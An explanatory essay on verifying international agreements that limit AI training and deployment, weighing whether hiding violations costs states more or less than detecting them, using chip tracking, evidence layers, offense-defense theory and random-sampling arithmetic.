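# Defense-Dominance and Offense-Dominance in Verifying Hidden AI Training and Deployment

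## What verifying an AI agreement involves

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. For AI, it would mean checking whether a state or company that promised to limit its AI systems is secretly training or running forbidden ones. The verifier is whoever does the checking, which could be another state, an international body, or an auditor. The evader is a party that signs the agreement and then secretly breaks it. Researchers disagree about which side has the easier job. Verification is defense-dominant if detecting a significant violation costs the verifier less than hiding it costs the evader, and offense-dominant if hiding it costs less.

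How well an agreement can be verified affects whether states sign it at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. It also describes how new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the political options and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

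### Why the chips are the thing to watch

Training builds or changes an AI model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Deployment is inference at scale, for customers or within the developer's own organization. An agreement could restrict any of these, for example by capping the computation used in a training run or forbidding wide deployment of a model until it has passed certain tests. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the verifier's work is the same for either kind of restriction: establishing which models, data and code the computers actually ran, then checking whether they complied with the rule.

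The usual unit for a training cap is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A high-end AI chip of the time performed perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 3,000 of them would have needed a little over three months. This roughly matches Baker and colleagues' definition of "large-scale" AI computing as thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

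Chips are easier to police than the data, algorithms and electricity that AI also needs. Inspectors can count chips, whereas data and algorithms take up almost no physical space, and every other industry uses electricity too. Very few firms can make advanced chips, which also helps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks: one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

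Monitoring only large-scale computing can miss dangerous AI activity at smaller scales. Baker and colleagues accept this limit because the alternative would mean intruding on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware, with instruments more precise than anyone may have. But they concede that a frontier model may not need mass deployment to be dangerous. Algorithms also improve, and chips get faster and more numerous, so a violation that takes thousands of chips today will take fewer later. They conclude that verification probably cannot hold back a given capability forever, but it can keep the newest capabilities under observation while societies prepare defenses against them.

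### Declared and undeclared data centers

In verification schemes of this kind, each party first declares its data centers and what it runs in them. The verifier then checks that the declared data centers do only what the agreement permits and that no significant undeclared ones exist. At a declared data center, the verifier knows where the machines are, and the difficulty is learning what they are computing. To check for undeclared ones, the verifier has to search a whole territory for sites that may not exist.

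Baker and colleagues divide verification at declared sites into three problems. A party might lie about what it ran, report truthfully but still be in breach (for example, by openly training on prohibited data), or report only some of its work. To catch omissions, the verifier can use what they call compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours available at a site with those the verifier can confirm. A data center with 10,000 chips, for example, has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm declared work, idle time and maintenance totaling 7 million chip-hours, 200,000 remain unexplained, equivalent to about 280 chips running continuously all month. Under a rule aimed at thousands of chips over several months, a gap of that size is tolerable at one site but might not be if many sites each had one.

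The undeclared side includes hidden data centers and large collections of chips that one owner controls across many places. Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to track chips from the factory onward and rely less on searching for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish tracking new chips from finding existing ones, and they expect the search for existing chips to fail first as violations require less computing. According to a count they cite from the research group Epoch AI, only 15 percent of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips had been linked to identified facilities through public sources, though that effort looked only for large sites.

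A verifier needs to do well at both declared and hidden sites, because an evader who wants to avoid detection will pick the route with the lowest risk. Baker and colleagues therefore reason that the detection probability of the whole scheme (the chance of detecting a given violation within a stated time) is about that of its weakest part. If a verifier would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones, an informed evader would build a hidden site, and the scheme's detection probability would be about 30 percent. Baker and colleagues note that an evader might instead combine small violations of several kinds, in which case the chance of detection could be higher or lower.

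### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an entire agreement on its own. One layer uses security features in AI chips, which can keep trustworthy logs of what the chips run. Two use separate devices. Network taps intercept the data passing between chips, while analog sensors such as power meters provide readings that the verifier compares with what the declared work should consume. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. To guard against hidden sites, the verifier in the device-based layers would also track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections and ownership records. Satellite images, inspections of suspected hidden sites, financial audits and suppliers' sales documents are supplements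 in this scheme, because each covers too little or can be evaded in an obvious way.

The layers have different weaknesses. Logs from inside the chip would give the most detailed view, but the verifier may not trust the company that made the chip, and owners might have to replace chips with poor security. Taps and sensors can go onto existing chips, but their estimates have a margin of error because they observe from outside, and tight coverage might take one device per chip, or millions in total. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology and have long precedents in other fields. How well they would work depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal those people are. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers could fall as AI takes over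 more of the engineering, although people still have to build and maintain the data centers.

Even the supplements can be useful in combination. A state that hides a data center from satellites probably needs unusual construction and more contractors, and every contractor is a possible informant. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as "largely independent", and much of the optimism about verification depends on that independence.

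### With and without the other side's consent

A state can collect some of this evidence without the other side's cooperation, using satellites, seismometers and other intelligence tools known as national technical means. For AI, Wasil and colleagues include remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence in this category. Cooperative monitoring covers the inspections, instruments and records that the inspected party has agreed to. Examples from Wasil and colleagues include visits to data centers, chip factories and AI developers, along with chips that report their own location or use.

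Whistleblowing depends partly on a government's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues count whistleblowers among national technical means because an insider can talk without the government's approval. But Baker and colleagues think a whistleblower program works much better if the verifier regularly meets employees in person, and a government can refuse to allow those meetings.

Harack and colleagues are skeptical about how much a verifier can learn without the inspected state's consent. Satellites and spies can show roughly how much a rival is investing in chips and power, and they make it riskier for the rival to leave a site out of its declaration. But they cannot reliably show what every data center in the rival state is computing from day to day. The verifier needs the state's cooperation to learn that, and the state has reason to be wary because the same access that proves compliance could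 expose model weights, trade secrets or military work. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

One proposed method would limit what an inspection reveals. As a data center works, its hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them. The inspected party would later bring the actual data and code to a neutral data center that both sides had built and examined. There, the data and code would be checked against the commitments to confirm that they were the ones originally used. The verifier's tests would then run on them, and only the results would leave the data center. Both sides would also have to inspect the hardware beforehand and keep monitoring it afterward.

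### The assumed evader

Researchers on AI verification mostly assume a formidable opponent. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China would check on each other if the most capable state agencies were trying to evade verification while physically holding the chips. Such a state might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. It would also tolerate inefficiency, and Scher and Thiergart caution that it may accept methods companies avoid today because they cost somewhat more.

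They argue that verification and enforcement should therefore increase the resources needed to cheat by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long as normal. They think weaker measures can still be worth having, especially in combination. A company hiding from its own government would be easier to catch than a state, because it would have less money and no intelligence service. Conclusions about the hardest case may therefore be too pessimistic for domestic regulation.

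### Where things stand in late 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Most verification tools are at an earlier stage. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expected that evaders could get around both the on-chip and off-chip verification layers until researchers had made substantial progress.

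Some prototypes now exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot the hardware firm is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps and a system that recomputes work to check it. The same post describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team (specialists who try to defeat the system) controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. As a developer, Amodo has an interest in the field's success, and one rack is far smaller than a national fleet of data centers. Other proposals have not been built, including the traffic-recording gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which the paper presents as a schematic.

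In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, writes that because of this gap, states that agreed now to pause training would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that the centers stayed off. The data centers could start up again once the newer tools were ready. A verifier can confirm that a building has no power far more easily than it can confirm that a working cluster is doing only inference.

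The United States and China have no binding agreement limiting AI training or deployment, so none of these tools is being used to verify one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a detailed agreement in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of training, with verification as a key part. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that two months later Presidents Trump and Xi finished a summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement.

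The two governments agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. The alert channel works only if the country with the incident decides to use it, and neither the channel nor the dialogue lets one country inspect the other's data centers. The dialogue also carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

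## What "defense-dominant" means when applied to verification

The language of offense and defense dominance comes from the study of war, where the offense-defense balance is the ease of attacking compared with the ease of defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) treat a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the foundation of the idea. In Jervis's account, if a state must spend more than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, offense has the advantage, and even a state that only wants to be safe has reason to arm heavily or strike first. If defense is cheaper, neighbors can all protect themselves without alarming one another much.

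Jervis also asked whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When they can, a state preparing to attack reveals its intent by what it buys. A fortress cannot be used to invade, but a tank can be used for either defense or attack. AI chips are more like tanks, because the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden work.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $6 billion of forces to overcome $2 billion of defending forces, the ratio is three. A higher ratio favors the defender.

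### Can anyone measure the balance?

Glaser and Kaufmann were responding to complaints that the theory had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. Critics including Jack Levy, Keir Lieber and Stephen Biddle have also argued that results in war depend on skill and strategy as much as on technology, and that scholars tend to infer the balance from who won.

Several historical cases support the critics. Before the First World War, European leaders expected quick, decisive offensives, but machine guns and barbed wire produced years of deadlock. German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but a well-placed French armored reserve might have cut them off with tanks of its own. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analysts concluded that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the defense's advantage, but later analysts were much less sure.

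The usual reply to the point about skill is to assess the balance as if both sides used their forces about as well as they could, so that a general's mistakes are not attributed to the weapons. Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* includes this assumption, "optimality", among four indicators taken from Glaser and Kaufmann. The other three are cost, territorial goals and the way a state employs its forces. The paper applies them to Taiwan and finds that drones can help the defender, but only if Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and adapts its military doctrine. This conditional finding suggests that the concept works better for a specific contest than for a whole era of technology.

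The same caution applies to verification. There is no binding AI agreement, so there are no past violations from which to infer the balance, and analysts have to estimate the costs in advance. This is easier for verification than for war in one respect, because a red team can rehearse an evasion fairly cheaply, though it may not match the abilities of a determined state.

### A cost ratio for hiding and finding

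In verification, the evader is the attacker. The verifier is the defender because it protects the agreement, even though it does the searching. The balance is the evader's cost of keeping the probability of detecting a violation of a given size below some level *p*, divided by the verifier's cost of raising that probability to *p*. Verification is defense-dominant if this ratio is above one and offense-dominant if it is below one.

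There is a circularity in this, because what hiding costs depends on how hard the verifier looks, and the reverse. Garfinkel and Dafoe deal with the same problem in the military case by fixing the defender's spending and asking for the smallest attack that would achieve a given level of success. For verification that gives

ratio = *H*(*V*) / *V*

where *V* is the verifier's spending and *H*(*V*) is the least the evader can spend on concealment and still keep the detection probability below *p*. (Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's spending on top, so their number rises as attack gets easier.) The rate of false alarms also has to stay fixed. Otherwise a verifier could reach any detection probability it liked by raising the alarm every day.

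An invented example shows how the ratio behaves. Suppose a country has registered a million AI chips, and inspectors check chips at random for $100 each. The evader secretly removes some of the chips for forbidden work. An inspector who checks an empty slot will notice the missing chip, unless the evader has paid $10,000 for a dummy that passes the check. The evader buys only enough dummies to keep the risk of being caught below *p* and leaves the other slots empty. The table uses the number of checks that gives the verifier its best ratio. In this example, that is always the number that forces the evader to fill half the empty slots with dummies.

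| Chips removed | Detection probability *p* | Verifier's checks | Evader's dummies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 90% | 1,535 ($153,500) | 1,500 ($15 million) | 98 |
| 100 | 90% | 46,050 ($4.6 million) | 50 ($500,000) | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10% | 2,107 ($210,700) | 50 ($500,000) | 2.4 |

If the violation involves 3,000 chips, enough for a large training run, the verifier has a very large advantage. If it involves 100 chips, perhaps a small deployment, the same inspectors at the same prices are at a ninefold disadvantage, which changing the number of checks would not reduce. Size affects both sides' costs. A larger violation leaves more empty slots, which makes it cheaper for inspectors to find one and more expensive for the evader to fill them. In this model, a violation ten times larger raises the ratio a hundredfold.

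The last row shows how much the result depends on *p*. If a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the evader, the small deployment also favors the verifier. Whether 10 percent is enough depends on what the evader stands to gain and lose.

Time can also reverse the result. Suppose the inspectors spread their 1,535 checks evenly over a year, while the 3,000-chip run lasts three months and the evader then puts the chips back. Only about 384 checks fall within the run, and even if the evader leaves every slot empty, those checks have a 68 percent chance of finding an empty slot. An evader who accepts any detection risk below 90 percent therefore needs no dummies. Restricted access is an even simpler way to reverse the result, since no number of checks helps if the chips come from buildings the inspectors may not enter.

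The prices are made up, and realistic ones would change the point at which the advantage shifts from one side to the other. A real verifier would also have other sources of evidence, such as informants and power meters. But the example still shows why the claim "verification favors the verifier" is incomplete unless it specifies a size, a detection probability, a period and a set of access rights.

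Nuclear verification is uneven in the same way. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium gives off detectable emissions or needs large, visible plants, whereas the final assembly of a weapon can happen in a small laboratory. Monitoring has therefore focused on the production of nuclear material. Access has also mattered. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors concentrated on declared sites and largely missed the secret Iraqi program that came to light in 1991. The agency later obtained broader inspection rights in countries that consented to them.

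A favorable ratio also does not mean that the evader gets caught. In the first row of the table, the evader spends 98 times as much as the verifier, but $15 million is a small sum for the state that Scher and Thiergart imagine, which has billions to spend on defeating verification. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that an analyst could measure investments in dollars, in military capability, or in the overall loss to the actor making them, and that the last is often the most relevant and the hardest to measure. For verification, that loss would include the secrets that honest parties expose to inspectors. A scheme could be cheap in dollars and still impose a greater overall loss than its members are willing to accept.

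### Where the claim about AI comes from

One can build the case for calling AI verification defense-dominant from points that researchers make separately, chiefly that there are few advanced chipmakers and that the layers of evidence are largely independent. The single-detection argument connects these points: the verifier needs to succeed only once, so the evader has to get past every layer for the whole length of the project.

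None of these points is a cost comparison on its own. Scher and Thiergart come closest, with their goal of making cheating several orders of magnitude more expensive than an ordinary training run. But that goal doesn't include what the verifier would have to spend to achieve it. A scheme that made a forbidden run 100 times as expensive could still be offense-dominant if the monitoring cost more than the concealment.

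### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe mainly ask what happens to the balance between attacker and defender when both increase their spending in proportion. In their models, the balance changes even though the ratio between their budgets stays the same.

The clearest example in "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" concerns software. Suppose a program has ten undiscovered flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none. Equal increases in effort help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling.

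They find the same pattern in invasions. Fortifying half a border gives much less than half the protection of fortifying all of it. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but did not extend the line along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan exploited the gap.

The pattern occurs if four conditions hold: an attack almost always fails at a point the defender has fully covered; with enough money, the defender can cover every point; at lower levels of spending, the attacker can find a poorly covered point; and succeeding there is worthwhile. If the defender can never cover everything, more spending may keep helping the attacker indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is likely for a warship defending itself against missiles, because interceptors filling the surrounding sky would get in one another's way.

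The article does not discuss verification, but its conditions carry over reasonably well if the "points" are the routes by which an evader could hide a violation. The conditions about gaps hold, since an informed evader will pick the least-watched route. Whether a fully monitored data center is safe from cheating depends on tools that are still prototypes. Complete coverage is the hardest condition to meet. A verifier can list the declared data centers and check each one, and can follow new chips out of a handful of factories, but it is much less clear that it can account for the chips already in the world.

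Verification may therefore behave like the software example for violations that need thousands of chips. Extra money may seem to achieve little until coverage is nearly complete, when the verifier would gain a real advantage. For violations small enough to fit in an ordinary building, verification may be more like missile defense. The results of a half-funded scheme could be a poor guide to what a complete one would achieve.

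Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated search tools might also make attackers and defenders more likely to find the same flaws, which helps the defender in the software model. Similarly, an evader and a verifier who used similar AI systems to search a monitoring scheme for weaknesses might find many of the same ones. This would help the verifier as long as it could fix them in time.

### When one side's technology improves faster

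Allison and Herzog simulated a race of this kind for nuclear weapons. They gave one score to the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, such as AI models, 3D printing and design software, and another to those that help others detect it, such as satellites and sensors. In 2025, the concealment score starts at 20 and the detection score at 50. When the scores are equal, a secret program has a roughly even chance of being discovered. When the concealment score is much higher, the chance of detection falls to its minimum of 10 percent.

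The concealment score rises along a smooth curve toward a ceiling of 120, because commercial demand drives the underlying technology. The detection score rises in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade detection after a crisis. In the ordinary case, it gains five points in year three and four points in year seven. In Allison and Herzog's "moonshot" case, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. They assume that, across all states, a secret program starts about once every 20 years.

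The table gives the chance of at least one undetected program within ten years and shows when, according to the equations, concealment overtakes detection.

| Initial doubling time of concealment technology | Ordinary upgrades: chance (overtaking) | Moonshot: chance (overtaking) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% (year 6.3) | 0.3% (year 10.3) |
| 25 months | 23% (year 4.4) | 12% (year 7.2) |
| 7 months | 33% (year 1.1) | 32% (year 1.4) |

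Nearly all the risk in the model builds up after concealment overtakes detection, so the moonshot helps by delaying that point. The delay is four years with slow growth and about four months with the fastest growth. The fastest case becomes much worse if states also grow bolder as detection weakens. When Allison and Herzog let the rate of attempts rise as much as fourfold, the chance of an undetected program reaches 76 percent, or 59 percent with the moonshot.

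Allison and Herzog emphasize that these numbers illustrate an argument and are not a forecast. The scores are their own assumptions, and the model subtracts one score from the other without accounting for what a point of detection costs, so it cannot yield a cost ratio. Its most encouraging result also depends on where the simulation stops. In the slow-growth case, the moonshot keeps detection ahead for the whole decade, but concealment would overtake it about four months later. The model's assumptions make this inevitable, because detection stops rising at 82 points while concealment can climb to 120. The assumed rate of attempts rests partly on four secret programs uncovered since 1991, a count that leaves out any programs nobody found.

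The finding about timing is more useful for AI. When concealment was improving quickly, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduced the risk more than making it twice as large. AI verification is under similar time pressure because the tools for data centers still need years of work, while the number of chips needed for a given violation keeps falling. In the invented example above, if better algorithms let an evader do the same forbidden training with 300 chips instead of 3,000, the verifier's best ratio would fall from 98 to just under one.

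## Whether the evader must succeed every time

The single-detection argument, that the verifier needs only one success while the evader needs an unbroken run of them, has four premises:

- A violation gives the verifier many chances to notice it.
- Those chances are largely independent, so escaping one does not make it easier to escape the next.
- The verifier recognizes a detection for what it is.
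- The detection brings a response that ends the project.

Recognition and response matter only after an alarm. The chance of an alarm depends on how often the evader is exposed to detection and how independent those exposures are, and simple probability shows how much each contributes.

### Why the intruder's advantage does not carry over

People who work in computer security are used to the opposite conclusion, because a company has to protect every machine while an intruder needs only one with a flaw. Suppose each attempt to break in has a 1 percent chance of working. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 63 percent. The intruder loses very little when an attempt fails and so has no reason to stop trying.

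Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, a post for security professionals, describes both this familiar problem and its reverse. Once inside, an intruder leaves many traces, and the defender needs to notice only one of them to begin an investigation. The more machines the intruder takes over, the more likely somebody is to notice. The same attack can therefore favor the intruder at entry and the defender afterward.

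Secretly breaking an AI agreement is mostly like the period after an intruder has broken in. The evader already controls the computers, so it doesn't need to break in, but it has to keep a large activity hidden for months. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) calls this an "inversion of the fortress problem". An openly hostile attacker can try any method as often as it likes, but a state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement while breaking it loses its cover the first time a method fails.

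Cankaya takes this kind of opponent from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2007) define a covert adversary as one that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, and they had diplomacy in mind as well as business. They require a protocol to catch any attempt to cheat with at least some fixed probability, but a lucky cheater may still learn the other side's secrets. Accepting that risk let them design protocols that are much more efficient than those that withstand every attack. Cankaya expects a similar gain in efficiency in AI verification.

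Bejtlich also warns that defenders can notice only what they have the means to observe, and that security teams often lack those means because other departments own the computers. This problem is harder for a verifier, because the suspected evader owns the computers.

### How exposure accumulates

If the verifier has *n* independent chances to notice a violation, each with probability *p*, the probability of at least one detection is

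1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The evader escapes each time with probability 1 − *p* and must do so *n* times in a row. With a 10 percent chance of detection each month, a two-year project has a 92 percent chance of being detected. The cumulative probability passes 50 percent in the seventh month.

By the same formula, short projects are much safer for the evader. At 10 percent a month, a three-month training run has only a 27 percent chance of detection. Bejtlich's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) acknowledges that intruders are harder to detect when they stay briefly and take little data, but treats this as good news because they also do less damage. This is less reassuring for AI, because a training run that ends after three months leaves behind a finished model, which the evader can keep and copy.

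The risk of a leak similarly grows with the number of people who know. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about companies that might secretly use AI to automate AI research, lists this risk among the common objections to the idea. Suppose each insider has a 0.5 percent chance of telling the verifier. If all 287 people credited on GPT-4 knew, the chance of at least one report would be 76 percent. If only the 85 whom OpenAI listed as core contributors knew, it would be 35 percent, and with 20 people it would be just under 10 percent. An evader would also choose those 20 for their loyalty, which would lower each person's chance of reporting below 0.5 percent. Baker and colleagues expect this kind of counterintelligence, in which the state vets a small group and keeps it under surveillance.

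The same forum post considers whether automated research could produce extremely powerful systems within a few months. Such a project might need less time and fewer people, and each of these would weaken the single-detection argument.

The risk of detection also varies over the life of a project. Buying chips, hiring contractors and putting up a building probably attract more attention than running the finished cluster. Suppose the monthly risk is 30 percent during three months of construction and 2 percent during the 21 months that follow. The total risk is 78 percent, but an evader who gets through construction faces only a 35 percent risk over the rest of the project. A verifier that starts monitoring after construction would therefore miss the months when detection is most likely.

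An evader may still be caught after its project has ended. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could store programs securely until it has better ways to analyze them. Cankaya points out that forged monitoring data must also withstand mathematical proofs that are not yet practical. Even an evader that knows it can defeat this year's tests cannot know what tests will exist in five years. The risk of later detection is more useful for deterring a violation than for stopping one, because the evader may have had the full benefit of the model by the time it is caught.

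A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. Suppose the verifier's estimate of 10 percent a month is correct on average, but half of all evaders have a hiding place that none of its methods can reach, while the other half face a 20 percent risk each month. Over two years, the overall chance of detection is only 50 percent, rather than the 92 percent the formula gives, because the verifier finds nearly everyone in the exposed half and no one in the other. The months are not independent, because an evader that the verifier missed in January is more likely to have a good hiding place, and so the verifier is more likely to miss it again in February. Uncertainty of this kind always makes the true cumulative probability lower than the formula gives for the average.

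### When layers fail together

Assuming that different kinds of evidence are independent raises the same problem. If the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe were independent and each had a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it 88 percent of the time. Wasil and colleagues compare such combinations to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. But an evader looks for a path where the holes line up rather than choosing one at random.

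The table shows how much depends on this. Every layer has a 30 percent chance of success when the evader has no special method.

| How the layers fail | Six layers | Twelve layers | Limit as layers increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Independently, but with a 20% chance that the evader has one method that defeats them all | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| All together, because of a shared blind spot | 30% | 30% | 30% |

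With a shared blind spot, all six layers detect the same 30 percent of violations, so five of them add nothing. The middle row is probably closer to what a real scheme would face. In that row, doubling the number of layers raises the detection probability from 71 to 79 percent. Keeping six layers and halving the chance of a universal method, from 20 to 10 percent, raises it by the same amount.

Several layers might fail together because they use the same hardware. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would report their location using a private key stored inside them, and warn that someone who extracted the key could give a false location. A technique for extracting the key from one chip might well work on every chip of that design. If the chips also signed logs of what they had run, the verifier could lose its evidence about both location and use at once. Security flaws are common enough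 to make this a serious concern. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD, and note that manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after producing the chip.

Cankaya's design is meant to avoid relying on any one manufacturer. Each network tap would ideally consist of several very simple devices from different supply chains, which would perform the same calculation and compare results. The computers that evaluate the evidence would have to be more complex, and Cankaya accepts that this would give an attacker more opportunities.

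A shared source of data can cause the same problem. Power meters and network taps work only in buildings where someone has installed them, so for hidden data centers the technical layers depend on tracking the chips or on locks that stop chips from doing forbidden work. Baker and colleagues count the locks as only a partly independent backup, because installing them requires first finding the factories and perhaps the older computing clusters. If 5,000 chips are missing from the original inventory, every method that starts from that inventory will miss them too.

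Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and human intelligence all rely on roughly the same people, so a state that controls everyone who knows about a project could silence all three sources together. If these three personnel layers acted as one, the whole scheme's probability of detection would fall from 88 to 76 percent. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic that whistleblower programs and interviews would be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and break into computers, so even a very repressive state would probably not shut down all three layers at once.

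The verifier's own staff are another common point of failure, since one official might know both the inspection schedule and the results from many sensors. Hiring more inspectors can make this worse, because the evader needs to recruit only one of them. If each inspector has a 1 percent chance of secretly working for the evader, and any of them could reveal the schedule, the formula gives an inspectorate of 50 people about a 40 percent chance of a leak.

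The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at American nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). An additional guard may be an insider working for the attackers, guards may leave the work to one another, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as guards were added. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several safeguards. They show that redundancy can backfire under some conditions, not that a verifier should do without it. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by choosing sites at random just before each visit, so that nobody has a schedule to reveal.

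Connections between layers can also help the verifier. Anyone who tampers with chips or alters a design at the factory is a potential informant, like the contractors on a hidden building. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip design, because it requires several approvals and the company tests for anomalies. Suppose two independent layers each have a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, which gives a combined chance of 51 percent. If the evader completely defeats one layer but needs so many helpers that the other's chance of detection rises to 50 percent, the overall risk of detection falls by only one percentage point.

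*When the world's at stake* (2026), an article in War on the Rocks, argues that improving one part of AI verification can also make another part worse, because each additional assurance may expose valuable information, and efforts to protect that information leave more doubt. For example, a state that reluctantly accepted taps on its machines might become less willing to let inspectors talk to its engineers. An estimate of what a new layer adds should account for any cooperation the inspected state might withdraw in response.

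### Sampling the records

Random sampling has an advantage over these combinations of layers, because the verifier can create the independence itself. Suppose a data center has complete records of its work and 1 percent of them describe forbidden work. Each record that the verifier draws at random has a 99 percent chance of being innocent. The probability that 300 draws include at least one violation is therefore

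1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The chance of finding at least one violation depends on the share of records that violate the agreement and hardly at all on the total number, so 300 draws are about as good for a billion records as for a million. For a 95 percent chance, the verifier needs roughly three divided by that share, which means 3,000 samples if the share is 0.1 percent and 30,000 if it is 0.01 percent.

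In a large fleet, even a small share of the work can be a serious violation. A training run on 3,000 chips is only 0.3 percent of the work done by a million chips, and the verifier would need about 1,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of drawing part of it. Checking that many samples should be manageable if computers do it. Cankaya wants a system that can automatically screen millions of workloads a day.

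Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were processing, once every ten days on average in Shavit's numerical example. Inspectors would then examine enough randomly chosen chips to have a 90 percent chance of finding either a trace of any large forbidden training run or a chip that someone had tampered with. Shavit estimated that doing this for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more would take an organization about the size of the IAEA.

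In Cankaya's system, the network taps produce cryptographic commitments to every record before the verifier chooses which ones to examine. The evader therefore cannot change a record once the verifier has asked for it, and cannot tell in advance which records the verifier will choose.

Aumann and Lindell similarly use random choice to get a guarantee that holds against every possible cheater. In one version of their protocol, a party prepares ten scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other party opens nine of them, chosen at random, to check that they are correct. Someone who corrupts a single copy escapes only if that copy is the one left unopened, so the chance of detection is 90 percent. The 30 percent figures for the layers of evidence, by contrast, are estimates of how well sensors and informants would perform, and a clever evader could prove them wrong.

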